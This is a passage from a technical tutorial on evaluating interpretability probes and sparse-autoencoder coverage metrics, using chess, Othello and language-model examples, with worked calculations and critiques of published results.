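A high probe score can be as misleading as a low one. A probe may accurately predict "there is a knight on f3" because the network has computed where the knight is, because the hidden state merely preserves some recent moves from which the answer is easy to guess, or because the probe learned the answer from its training labels with little help from the network. Researchers usually start with controls on the probe, which take little effort, before they turn to the input.

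### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can learn labels that mean nothing. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, in the training data and in the test data. ELMo had no reason to compute these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which tag goes with which word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the control labels. For ELMo's first layer, the results were:

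| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Nonlinear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes were equally accurate on the real tags. But the nonlinear probe learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo had computed parts of speech. The linear probe's score is better evidence, although it also memorised many of the random tags. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate but less selective than probes on its second layer.

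In a game record, the move can take the place of the word. A researcher gives each move, such as "Nf3" or "exd5", a random label and trains the control probe to predict the label of the latest move. The result shows how easily the probe can map moves to arbitrary labels. Moves work better than whole prefixes, which rarely recur in chess, so no probe could learn a random label for each prefix and apply it to new games.

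*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) argues that researchers should always use the best probe available, however complex, rather than prefer a weaker one. It treats probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between the hidden state and the concept, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter estimate.

They are right if the aim is to measure mutual information. In chess, however, we don't need to estimate it, because any hidden state that preserves the prefix determines every square. The open question is how the network arranges that information. Testing whether a linear readout recovers the knight's position requires a probe restricted to weighted sums.

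### When the control task does not match the shortcut

Random labels test whether a probe can memorise arbitrary associations, but not for real associations between the input and the concept, which can account for much of a score. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity to follow 12 linguistic concepts through the training of two language models. In a further test, a probe read the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the next word, a verb, would be singular or plural. Its accuracy was 0.93, compared with 0.847 for a classifier that saw only the last word before the verb and 0.669 for always giving the more common answer. The last word alone therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the probe's advantage over a constant answer.

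The dataset may have created this shortcut. Every sentence had at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, so a plural noun just before the verb often meant the subject was singular. Assigning a random tag to each last word cannot reveal such a shortcut, because it breaks the link between the word and the right answer.

*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to detect ideas such as ambition in short texts. As a control, it randomised either the training labels or the input tokens, and accuracy on the original test set fell to about 50 per cent. With balanced labels this was almost certain, because a probe trained on random labels learns nothing about the real ones. Hewitt and Liang's control is more demanding because their random tags are the same in the training and test data, so a probe can raise its score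 by memorising them.

A simpler comparison was more informative. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the input vectors of all the tokens in a text, before any layer of Llama-3-8B processed them. A probe on this average detected ambition with 87 per cent accuracy, compared with 92 per cent for a probe on the last token's hidden state in the final layer. They point out that a probe on the average failed to track ambition through longer stories, where only two of 32 sentences contained it, while the probe on the latest hidden state succeeded. But that average covered the whole story so far, and an average over the current sentence would have been a fairer comparison.

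Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used no control tasks in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They trained probes to read how many times a letter occurs in a word, and no word appeared in both the training and the test data. A probe could not score well by memorising words, so a control task with random labels for each word would have given chance accuracy and added no information. This reasoning is sound, but it only rules out memorisation. Long words contain more of most letters, and a probe might rely on a word's length or a common ending instead of a count. The researchers could have checked this with a classifier that used only those properties.

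The control has to match the shortcut available in the data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from a language model's written-out reasoning and inserted each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each state by whether the model then answered correctly, and trained a linear probe to predict the label. Earlier states tend to lead to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. One control assigned a random label to each position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate.

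They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one. Averaged over 25 tasks, selectivity against the first control was 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.20 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But on one task, a set of questions about causes, Qwen's selectivity was −0.021, because the real probe scored only 0.524 and the control probe scored slightly higher. Selectivity can be negative because random labels tied to position may be easier to predict than the real ones. Against the second control, the same probe had a selectivity of +0.042. The standard deviation of its AUROC across test folds was 0.053, so neither selectivity differs clearly from zero.

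### Untrained networks

Another inexpensive control is to fit the same probe to a network of the same design with random weights:

gain from training = score on the trained network − score on the untrained network

Comparing the probe's score on the trained network with its score on an untrained one measures how much of the score depends on what the network learned. An untrained network still mixes its input and passes it on, so a probe may recover a good deal of information from it. Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that recurrent networks with random weights did strikingly well on syntactic tasks, but that the effect disappeared when the probes had less training data. The comparison is therefore worth repeating with several sizes of probe training set and several random initialisations.

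In the original Othello-GPT study, training raised the accuracy of nonlinear colour probes by about 24 points and linear colour probes by about 6. The 6-point gain could mean that the network computed part of the board in linear form, or only that training produced a tidier record of the moves, from which a linear probe can guess more squares. The untrained network scrambles its input, so probes on it can score lower than probes on a simple summary of that input.

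### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is to learn a concept from the hidden states. Imagine that two people both have the hidden states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. With K possible values, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without any help, at log₂ K bits each. Both people then train the same probe on these labels and use its predictions to encode the next block, up to label t₂. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue in this way. The total length is

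L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states)

where pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. A label to which the probe gives a high probability costs few bits.

Suppose we use a probe's predictions to encode 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and the first 100 take one bit each. With hidden states from layer A, the probe gives the true label a probability of 0.95 from then on, so each remaining label takes 0.074 bits and the total is about 167 bits. With hidden states from layer B, the probability is 0.6 until the probe has seen 500 labels and 0.95 afterwards. Labels 101 to 500 then take 0.737 bits each, which brings the total to about 432 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the concept is much easier to learn from layer A.

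Description length thus partly serves as a control task. A flexible probe can eventually memorise random tags, but it needs many examples to do so, and the tags for those examples take nearly as many bits to send as they would without the probe. Voita and Titov report that description length is more informative and more stable than accuracy. However, a short description does not show that the network computed the concept, since the concept may be just as easy to learn from the input. The researcher therefore has to compute the description length for an untrained network and for a summary of the input as well.

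### Usable information and conditional probing

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, define how much a particular family of probes can learn from a hidden state. Let V be the family, for example all linear probes, and let L_V(C | H) be the lowest average number of bits that any member of V needs to encode the concept C given the hidden state H. L_V(C) is the same quantity without the hidden state. The usable information is

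I_V(H → C) = L_V(C) − L_V(C | H)

The value x records whether the two coin flips a and b differ. Mutual information could not distinguish the plain pair, a and b, from the pair that mixes a with x, but usable information can. With linear probes, the plain pair holds 0 bits of usable information about x, and the mixed pair holds 1 bit. (A linear rule can still get three of the four cases right in the plain pair, but the penalty for confident mistakes is so large that a probe that outputs probabilities does best by answering one-half every time.) A layer that turned the plain pair into the mixed one would therefore raise the usable information, although by the data-processing inequality it could not increase the mutual information.

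Usable information describes the form of the concept in one layer, but the input may already hold the concept in that form. In *Conditional Probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues measure what a layer adds to a baseline B:

I_V(H → C | B) = L_V(C | B) − L_V(C | B, H)

One probe trains on the baseline alone and another on the baseline joined to the hidden state. The baseline was the language model's vector for each word before the model adds any context.

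Probing the baseline and the layer together is better than comparing separate probes, because a layer may add something new while discarding what the baseline already held. Suppose a written note is equally likely to be F or G, and equally likely to be natural or sharp, depending on a sign earlier in the bar. The baseline holds the letter, and a later layer holds only whether the note is sharp. A probe on either one identifies the pitch half the time, so comparing their scores suggests that the layer adds nothing. A probe on both gets every pitch right. Hewitt and colleagues found that, for the same reason, the deeper layers of language models add more to the word vectors than comparisons of separate probes had suggested.

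### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Conditional probing measures a gain, but a gain of 0.3 might be nearly everything a network could add or only a small part of it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each score on a scale between two reference points. The *floor* is what a declared set of simple inputs, O, already predicts. The *ceiling* is what the full prefix, X, can predict. For a numerical concept:

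floor = 1 − E[Var(C | O)] / Var(C)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(C | X)] / Var(C)

Var(C | O) is the variance that remains in the concept for someone who knows O, so the floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from O. The gap between the ceiling and the floor is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For labels such as black, white and empty, Garg uses accuracy instead of R². If the prefix determines the concept, the ceiling is 1. For example, in Wang and colleagues' test of singular and plural verbs, the last word gives a floor of 0.847. If the start of the sentence always determines the answer, U is (0.93 − 0.847) / (1 − 0.847), or about 0.54.

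A probe can score below the floor when the hidden state has lost some of the simple input or holds it in a form the probe cannot read. A score at or below the floor gives no evidence that the network computed anything beyond O.

### The Othello board against a floor

Garg used 1,000 new games to apply this method to the network that Li and colleagues had trained on random legal Othello games. Each floor came from a summary of the move list, and none of the summaries simulated flips. The first contained only the move number and the square's location. The second added the square's distance from the latest move and whether any of the last four moves was on the square. The third added which player placed a disc on the square and how long ago, so it described the board as it would look if discs never changed colour.

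| Summary | Floor, black/white | U, linear | U, nonlinear | Floor, mine/theirs | U, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location and move number | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Plus recent moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Plus who placed each disc | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The probes are the same in every row. The linear probe had an accuracy of 0.745 with the colour labels and 0.986 with the labels "mine" and "theirs". The nonlinear probe had an accuracy of 0.892 with the colour labels.

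Against the richest summary, U for the linear colour probe is (0.745 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), about −0.28, or −0.30 with unrounded figures. A classifier given only who placed each disc, with no information about flips, does better than the probe. This fits the earlier explanation that linear colour probes learned little beyond which squares were empty.

For "mine" and "theirs", the same calculation gives (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.92 with unrounded figures, so the linear probe recovers nearly everything that the flips add.

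The comparison is slightly unfair to the linear colour probe because the floor of 0.80 comes from gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can use nonlinear patterns. Using linear classifiers for both is a better test of whether the network has made the board easier to read linearly. When Garg did this, the floor fell to 0.76 and U rose to −0.07. Conditional probing led to the same conclusion. Adding the hidden state to the summary changed the accuracy for colour by −0.001, but raised it by 0.18 for "mine" and "theirs".

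The nonlinear probe's U of 0.45 is probably too low. Garg trained it on only about 4,700 positions per square and notes that its accuracy is therefore a lower bound. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probes classified 98.3 per cent of squares correctly, which would give a U of about 0.9 against the same floor.

### Places, truth and users

Garg also computed floors for three well-known findings about language models. The concepts in these findings depend on knowledge of the world, so the text determines them only for someone who has that knowledge. The floor here is what a classifier can learn from the wording with the probe's training data. Garg set the ceiling to 1, which can only lower a positive U. But a better classifier might find a higher floor, so the values are approximate.

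Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, reported that linear probes on Llama 2 could read the coordinates of named places and the dates of people and events. Garg's floor uses only the short runs of two to four letters in each name:

| Names | Floor (R²) | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model | U, 7B | U, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
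| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling predicts a surprising amount about location, but the probes recover most of the remaining headroom for the world and the US. They do not for New York City, where the larger model's score is within the floor's confidence interval. Some names there contain the borough or a number. Larger models may form a map of the city, as Gurnee and Tegmark suggested, or they may just make better use of these clues.

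*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports that language models represent whether a statement is true along a linear direction. In most of the paper's datasets, wording alone predicts truth barely better than chance. But in two datasets of statements that compare numbers, it scores 0.97 and 0.99, so a probe trained and tested on those statements shows very little about whether the model represents truth.

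Tests on a different kind of statement are more convincing. Garg trained a wording classifier on both number datasets and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, where its accuracy was 0.49. The published probes scored 0.97, which gives a U of 0.94. For another pair of datasets, the wording classifier scored 0.50 on negated translations and the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99.

A floor can also fall far below chance. A wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the same clues indicated the opposite answer. The two published probes scored 0.07 and 0.55 on this test. U has no useful meaning when the floor is this low, so Garg compares the raw scores.

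The finding about users holds up least well. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat itself had written these conversations while playing users with particular attributes, so the text revealed the attributes by design. When Garg trained the classifier on one model's conversations and tested it on the other's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so some of the clues came from the style of the model it was trained on. The published scores therefore neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat builds a model of its user. Because the classifier's accuracy is already close to 1, even a one-point difference changes U a great deal, and the raw comparison is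 again more informative.

### When the data change

The headroom can shrink because the floor rises, which happens when the concept depends on little beyond the simple inputs, or because the ceiling falls, which happens when the prefix reveals little about what else the concept depends on. Either change can raise or lower a raw score even if the network represents the concept just as well as before.

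Garg tested this with small transformers that combine the results of several studies of the same effect. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance, σᵢ². The true effects vary between studies with a hidden variance τ², and the best weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). Garg probed for the logarithm of the total weight. The floor is the score for predicting this value from the sampling variances alone. The ceiling is below 1 because τ² can be inferred only imperfectly from the reported estimates, but Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly because Garg had generated the data.

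The transformers trained on data in which τ² was usually the larger source of variation. Garg then tested them on data in which sampling variance dominated. For the largest network, the results were:

| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Score (R²) | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Shifted | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell by more than a third, and the error of the network's own predictions rose twelvefold. But the ceiling fell even more steeply, and the probe still recovered about the same share of the headroom. Without the ceiling, a researcher would probably conclude that the representation had broken down. Conditional probing without a ceiling would also have been misleading, since the gain from adding the hidden state fell from 0.58 to 0.31 with linear probes.

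Garg concludes that the information was lost from the data, not from the representation. This convincingly explains the probe's result, but the network may still have handled the shift badly. Its prediction error rose from 1.03 times to about twice that of an ideal predictor that knows τ². Some of this increase is unavoidable because the network never sees τ², but Garg did not calculate how much.

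### Choosing the floor

In the Othello table, the linear colour probe recovers a third of the headroom above the poorest summary and none above the richest. The conclusion therefore depends on which summary is used as the floor, and a researcher who chooses the floor after seeing the scores can make many results look either impressive or negligible.

For "there is a knight on f3", one floor might use only the move number. A second might add whether "Nf3" occurs in the move list, and a third whether a later move captured on f3 or could have taken the knight elsewhere. The third would nearly always be right, leaving a probe almost no room to score higher. That would make this concept a poor test of whether the network tracks the knight, but it wouldn't be evidence that the network fails to. A square that many pieces cross would make a better test. A floor that replays the whole game scores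 1, so no probe can beat it. A useful floor includes the shortcuts a sceptic would suggest and leaves out the computation in question, as Garg's richest Othello summary leaves out the flips.

Garg advises researchers to declare the simple inputs, the full input and the concept before looking at any probe scores. If no single floor is obvious, they should report a nested series of summaries, each containing the one before. A reader can then see which piece of input removes the effect.

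The ceiling must be estimated with the same care when the prefix does not determine the concept. In the experiment with combined studies, a linear classifier estimated the ceiling at 0.63 instead of its exact value of 0.82. This underestimate raised U on the original data from 0.78 to 0.95.

The floor is also an estimate with its own error. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) asked whether probes can tell test questions that a language model saw in training from questions it did not see. These sets often differ in wording, so Braun combined a random-label control with a correction for the surface difference between them. When Braun re-estimated the correction with different random splits of the data, its standard deviation was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the random-label results used to judge significance. The only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun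 accounted for this variation.

The same problem probably affects Garg's floors. Garg's confidence intervals for places and Othello come from resampling the test data without refitting the classifier, so they leave out the variation that Braun measured and may be too narrow. This matters little for "mine" and "theirs", where the probe scores far above the floor, but it could matter for headlines or New York City.

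### A checklist by type of concept

For every type of concept, it makes sense to fit the same probe to an untrained network and to keep related sequences out of the test set. The choice of other controls depends on which shortcuts the data allow.

| Type of concept | Likely shortcut | Controls to run |
|---|---|---|
| Property of one symbol, such as a word's part of speech | The probe memorises a label for each symbol | One random label per symbol; test symbols that are absent from the training data |
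| State built up over many moves, such as a board square or a street location | A summary of the moves that skips the decisive rule | Nested floors that stop short of the rule; conditional probing on the richest one |
| State of a small automaton | The last few symbols usually settle the state | Floors from the last one, two and three symbols |
| Belief state | Recent symbols, or the next-symbol probabilities | Floors from each of these; shuffled labels on new positions |
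| Quantity that the prefix only partly reveals | A change in the data moves the score | A separate floor and ceiling for each dataset |
| Fact about the world, such as a location or the truth of a statement | Spelling or wording | A floor from letters and words; tests on a different kind of text |
| Trait that a writer set out to express | Telltale words | A floor from the words alone; texts by other writers; texts that do not state the trait |
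| Property that varies along the sequence | The probe reads the position | One random label per position; real labels shuffled within each position |

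## Measuring coverage: whether single units match concepts

A linear probe for "there is a knight on f3" may put some weight on every number in the hidden state, so a high score doesn't show that any one of them stands for the knight. *Coverage* tests whether single units match concepts. To compute it, researchers list a set of concepts, find the single unit that best predicts each one, and average those units' scores. The units can be the network's own neurons, but these often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually take the units from a sparse autoencoder.

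*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* describes an earlier version of the idea, in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic checked how many chemical elements had a matching unit in a language model. Such matches are hard to score in ordinary text because a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal, a problem that chess avoids.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

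Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on hidden states saved from the original network. It rewrites each hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ + b

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction of length 1, and b is a constant vector. The number fᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i, which is zero when the unit is off and positive when it is on. The standard design computes the activations with one layer and the reconstruction x̂ with another:

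f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b

The columns of W_d are the directions dᵢ. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖ + λ(f₁(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with every active unit, so the SAE activates a unit only if this reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer units active. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long. Training uses no concept labels.

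The penalty also makes activations too small. Many SAEs add it to the squared error, so if a hidden state is exactly 5 times one direction, they minimise (5 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 5 − λ/2 instead of 5. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K largest activations. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) replaces each fᵢ in the penalty with fᵢᵖ and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 0.2, the penalty on an activation of 5 is only 1.38 times the penalty on an activation of 1, so the total penalty comes close to counting the active units.

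Sparsity does not guarantee one unit per concept. In the earlier two-bit example, the network stores a and x mixed together as (a + x)/√2 and (a − x)/√2. An SAE could have one direction for each value of a and one for each value of x. Two units would then be active at a time, each at 1, and the penalty would be 2λ. The SAE could also have one direction for each of the four possible hidden states, (0, √2), (√2, 0), (0, −√2) and (−√2, 0). Only one unit would then be active, at √2, and the penalty would be about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the hidden states exactly, but the second has the lower penalty, and each of its units stands for a combination of a and x.

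### The coverage score

Karvonen and colleagues start with a list of yes-or-no concepts. The chess list has 768, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. The Othello list has 128, because a disc on each of the 64 squares can belong to the player to move or to the opponent. In chess, they use only the hidden states at the full stop before each of White's moves, as in "26.", because the board is not well defined halfway through a move.

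They also leave out chess pieces on their starting squares, which a unit could predict from the position in the text. The first layer contains very little information about the board, yet an SAE on that layer scored 0.52 for board reconstruction when these pieces were included and 0.01 when they were left out.

The next step turns each unit into a classifier. Unit i answers yes if its activation exceeds a fraction t of its maximum over the dataset:

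fᵢ(x) > t · fᵢᵐᵃˣ

Karvonen and colleagues try values of t from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the best is usually 0.2 or less. They then compare the unit's answers with the true labels. Precision P is the share of the unit's yes answers that are right, recall R is the share of the concept's true cases that the unit finds, and the F1 score is 2PR/(P + R). Coverage takes the highest F1 among all units for each concept and averages these over the list G:

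coverage = (1/|G|) Σ max F1(unit i, concept g)

The sum runs over the concepts and the maximum over the units. In the paper's formula, the threshold t is chosen separately for each concept, but the text describes one t for the whole list. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) uses a single t. Separate thresholds can raise the score but never lower it, so researchers should state which method they used.

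Suppose a concept is true at 200 of 1,000 positions. Unit A fires at 120 of them and unit B at the other 80, and neither fires anywhere else. A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, so its F1 is 0.75. B has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, so its F1 is about 0.57. The concept's coverage score is the higher of the two, 0.75, even though the rule "A or B fires" identifies the concept perfectly.

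### Board reconstruction

In the second score by Karvonen and colleagues, several units can cover one concept together. On 1,000 games, they label each unit with every concept for which its precision is at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a concept is true whenever at least one unit with that label fires. They compute F1 for each predicted board and average over the boards. In the example, A and B both receive the label, so together they score 1.

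A unit can have several labels. One that fires only when a white pawn is on e4 and a white knight is on f3 has perfect precision for both pieces, but low recall for each if the two often appear separately. It adds little to coverage but helps reconstruct the board. Karvonen and colleagues found many such units in chess and use them to explain why reconstruction scores there are much higher than coverage.

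Coverage and reconstruction also weight piece placements differently. Coverage gives a black king on a1 the same weight as a white pawn on e4, although a black king is very rarely on a1. Reconstruction scores whole boards, so common placements matter more.

Reconstruction can also be lower than coverage. If a unit fires at all 200 positions where the concept is true and at 20 others, its F1 is 0.95, but its precision is only 0.91, which is too low for the unit to count towards reconstruction. This is roughly what happened with "the player to move can give check", which had a coverage of 0.54 and a reconstruction score of 0.27.

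### The chess and Othello results

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the hidden states after the sixth of eight layers. The table gives the best score of each kind:

| Readout | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
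| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The paper's appendix gives lower chess scores for the trained network, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. It is unclear why they differ.

The gap between 0.48 and 0.98 shows that for many concepts, no single unit in these SAEs was a good match. The linear probe still reads nearly all of the board from the chess network, and the probe's weights give a direction in the network for each piece on each square. The reconstruction score of 0.85 suggests that groups of units often contain information that no single unit captures.

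The two-bit example shows the same pattern. A linear probe recovers x perfectly from the mixed pair. In the SAE with one unit per hidden state, a different unit fires in each of the two cases where x is +1. The best single unit therefore has an F1 of 0.67, while the two together reconstruct x perfectly.

A unit of a standard SAE also has the same form as a linear probe: its activation exceeds the threshold exactly when a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers exceeds some constant. But its weights come from training the SAE to reconstruct hidden states with few active units, rather than from labels as a probe's do. Coverage therefore tests whether training without labels finds the concept's direction. Coverage depends on the SAE as well as the network. For the same network, SAEs with 8,192 units had higher coverage than those with 4,096, although older measures of SAE quality hardly distinguished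 them. To test whether the network itself gives a concept its own coordinate, a researcher can compute the same score for the 512 numbers in its hidden state.

Karvonen and colleagues take the gap as a sign that SAEs do not capture all the information in the hidden states. This is probably true, since an SAE's reconstruction is never exact. But the board reconstruction score is weak evidence for it, because the rule discards a unit with a precision of 0.94 and cannot use a unit that fires when a piece is absent. A linear probe fitted to all the SAE's activations would be a better test.

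### Concepts beyond single squares

The paper also scores concepts that concern strategy or the rules:

| Concept | Linear probe | Coverage, trained network | Coverage, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| An en passant capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player to move may still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| The player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
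| The player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| A piece cannot move without exposing its king | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The high coverage for the queen is weak evidence that the network tracks it, because the untrained network scores almost as well. Players tend to lose their queens as a game goes on, so the move number is a good predictor of whether a queen is still on the board. In the last row, the linear probe also does badly, so the SAE is not the only reason for the low coverage.

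Kutasov and Steinberg, in *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, found a shortcut in what appears to be the clearest success, the detection of check. They examined 30 units that had counted as perfect detectors. Game records mark a check with a plus sign, which is redundant because the moves already determine whether the king is under attack. When Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the sign, the 30 units almost never fired. The network's chance of predicting a legal move fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 60 per cent, which they consider too high for a network that had lost all information about the check.

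The units therefore depend on a written symbol, and the network seems to have other information about check that these units don't capture. Some of the units also fired mainly for one kind of attacker, such as a knight. Such a unit can have perfect precision but not perfect recall, so "perfect" cannot have meant an F1 of 1 for all 30 units.

The comparison with an untrained network did not reveal this shortcut. The untrained network's coverage of check was only 0.13, probably because the plus sign comes several characters before the full stop and random weights do not carry it forward in a form that a single unit can detect. A floor computed from the input would have revealed the shortcut, since the rule "the last move ends in a plus sign" scores 1.

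### How F1 depends on the frequency of the concept

A unit that is always on can have a respectable F1 without carrying any information. If the concept is true at a share p of positions, the unit's precision is p and its recall is 1, so

F1 = 2p/(1 + p)

For a concept present at a share p of positions, a unit that is always on has an F1 of 0.02 at p = 0.01, 0.40 at p = 0.25 and 0.67 at p = 0.5. A unit that fires at random at a share q of positions has an expected precision of p and recall of q, so its F1 is about 2pq/(p + q), which is lower than that of the always-on unit. I calculated these baselines, and the comparisons with them below, from the definition of F1. They are not results from Karvonen and colleagues.

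For chess, the mean baseline is at most 0.08, far below a coverage of 0.48. The board holds at most 32 pieces, so the 768 concepts are true in no more than 4.2 per cent of positions on average.

The baseline is much higher for Othello. A game starts with 4 discs and each move adds one, so over a full game discs occupy about 53 per cent of the 64 squares on average. If each player owns about half of the discs, p averages about 0.265 and the baseline is about 0.42. The untrained network's coverage of 0.27 is lower, possibly because of an averaging error. According to Cao and colleagues, the scoring program averages over 192 concepts but never scores the 64 for empty squares, so Othello coverage cannot exceed 128/192, or 0.667. If the published figures come from the same program, the corrected coverage is 0.78 for the trained network and about 0.41 for the untrained one, which is close to the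 baseline. The correction would also remove more than half of the apparent gap between the SAEs and the linear probe.

Chess may have a smaller problem of the same kind. Pawns never stand on the first or last rank, so 32 of the 768 concepts are never true. Another 32 are for pieces on their starting squares, which Karvonen and colleagues do not score. If the average still includes these 64 concepts, chess coverage cannot exceed 0.92.

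The most useful baseline is the mean of 2p/(1 + p) over the same list, where p is the fraction of test positions at which the concept is true. It should appear next to the score for an untrained network, because the two measure different things. For example, the untrained network scored 0.52 for "can give check", and an always-on unit would score the same if the concept were true at 35 per cent of positions.

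For that concept, the linear probe on the untrained network scored 0.19, less than the best single unit. A linear classifier should never do worse than a thresholded unit of a standard SAE, because the unit is also a linear classifier. The probe probably scored lower because the researchers chose the unit's threshold to maximise F1, while a probe that estimates probabilities mostly predicts that a concept is absent when the concept is uncommon and its input carries little information about it. A fair comparison would choose both thresholds in the same way.

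### Between one unit and all of them

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) introduced *k-sparse probing*, in which the researcher chooses the k best units and fits a linear probe to those alone. This covers the range between coverage, which uses one unit, and an ordinary linear probe, which uses every coordinate. With k = 1, it tests whether a single neuron carries the concept. In the example of A and B, one unit gives an F1 of 0.75 and two give a perfect score.

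The hard part is choosing the units. A dictionary of 8,192 units contains about 34 million pairs, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. *A is for Absorption* (2024) uses a shortcut from Gurnee and colleagues, which first fits a probe to all the units with a penalty on the size of its weights, then keeps the k units with the largest weights and fits an ordinary probe to them.

Even at k = 1, this test differs slightly from coverage. A probe can use a unit that fires exactly when there is no knight on f3 by giving it a negative weight. Coverage gives that unit no credit because it treats firing only as a prediction that the concept is present.

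A plot of the score against k is more informative than the score at either end of the range. If the score matches that of the full probe at two or three units, the SAE has divided the concept among a few units. If it keeps rising up to several hundred, either the concept is spread across many units or the probe is combining related concepts to detect it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives an example of such combining. If a model represents "red" and "triangle" as two directions, a linear probe on their sum can detect red triangles, even though the model has no separate representation of them. A probe on one unit cannot combine units, so a high score at k = 1 is stronger evidence of a dedicated unit.

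In both methods, the researcher should choose the units on one set of games and score them on another. With thousands of units and ten thresholds to choose from, some unit will match a rare concept by chance.

### Later coverage tests

Researchers have since used the board-game scores to compare new designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that its SAEs scored about as well as other SAEs on chess when up to 150 units were active at a time, but worse above that. The paper notes that 150 is large for a network whose hidden state has only 512 coordinates. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) also uses the chess coverage score.

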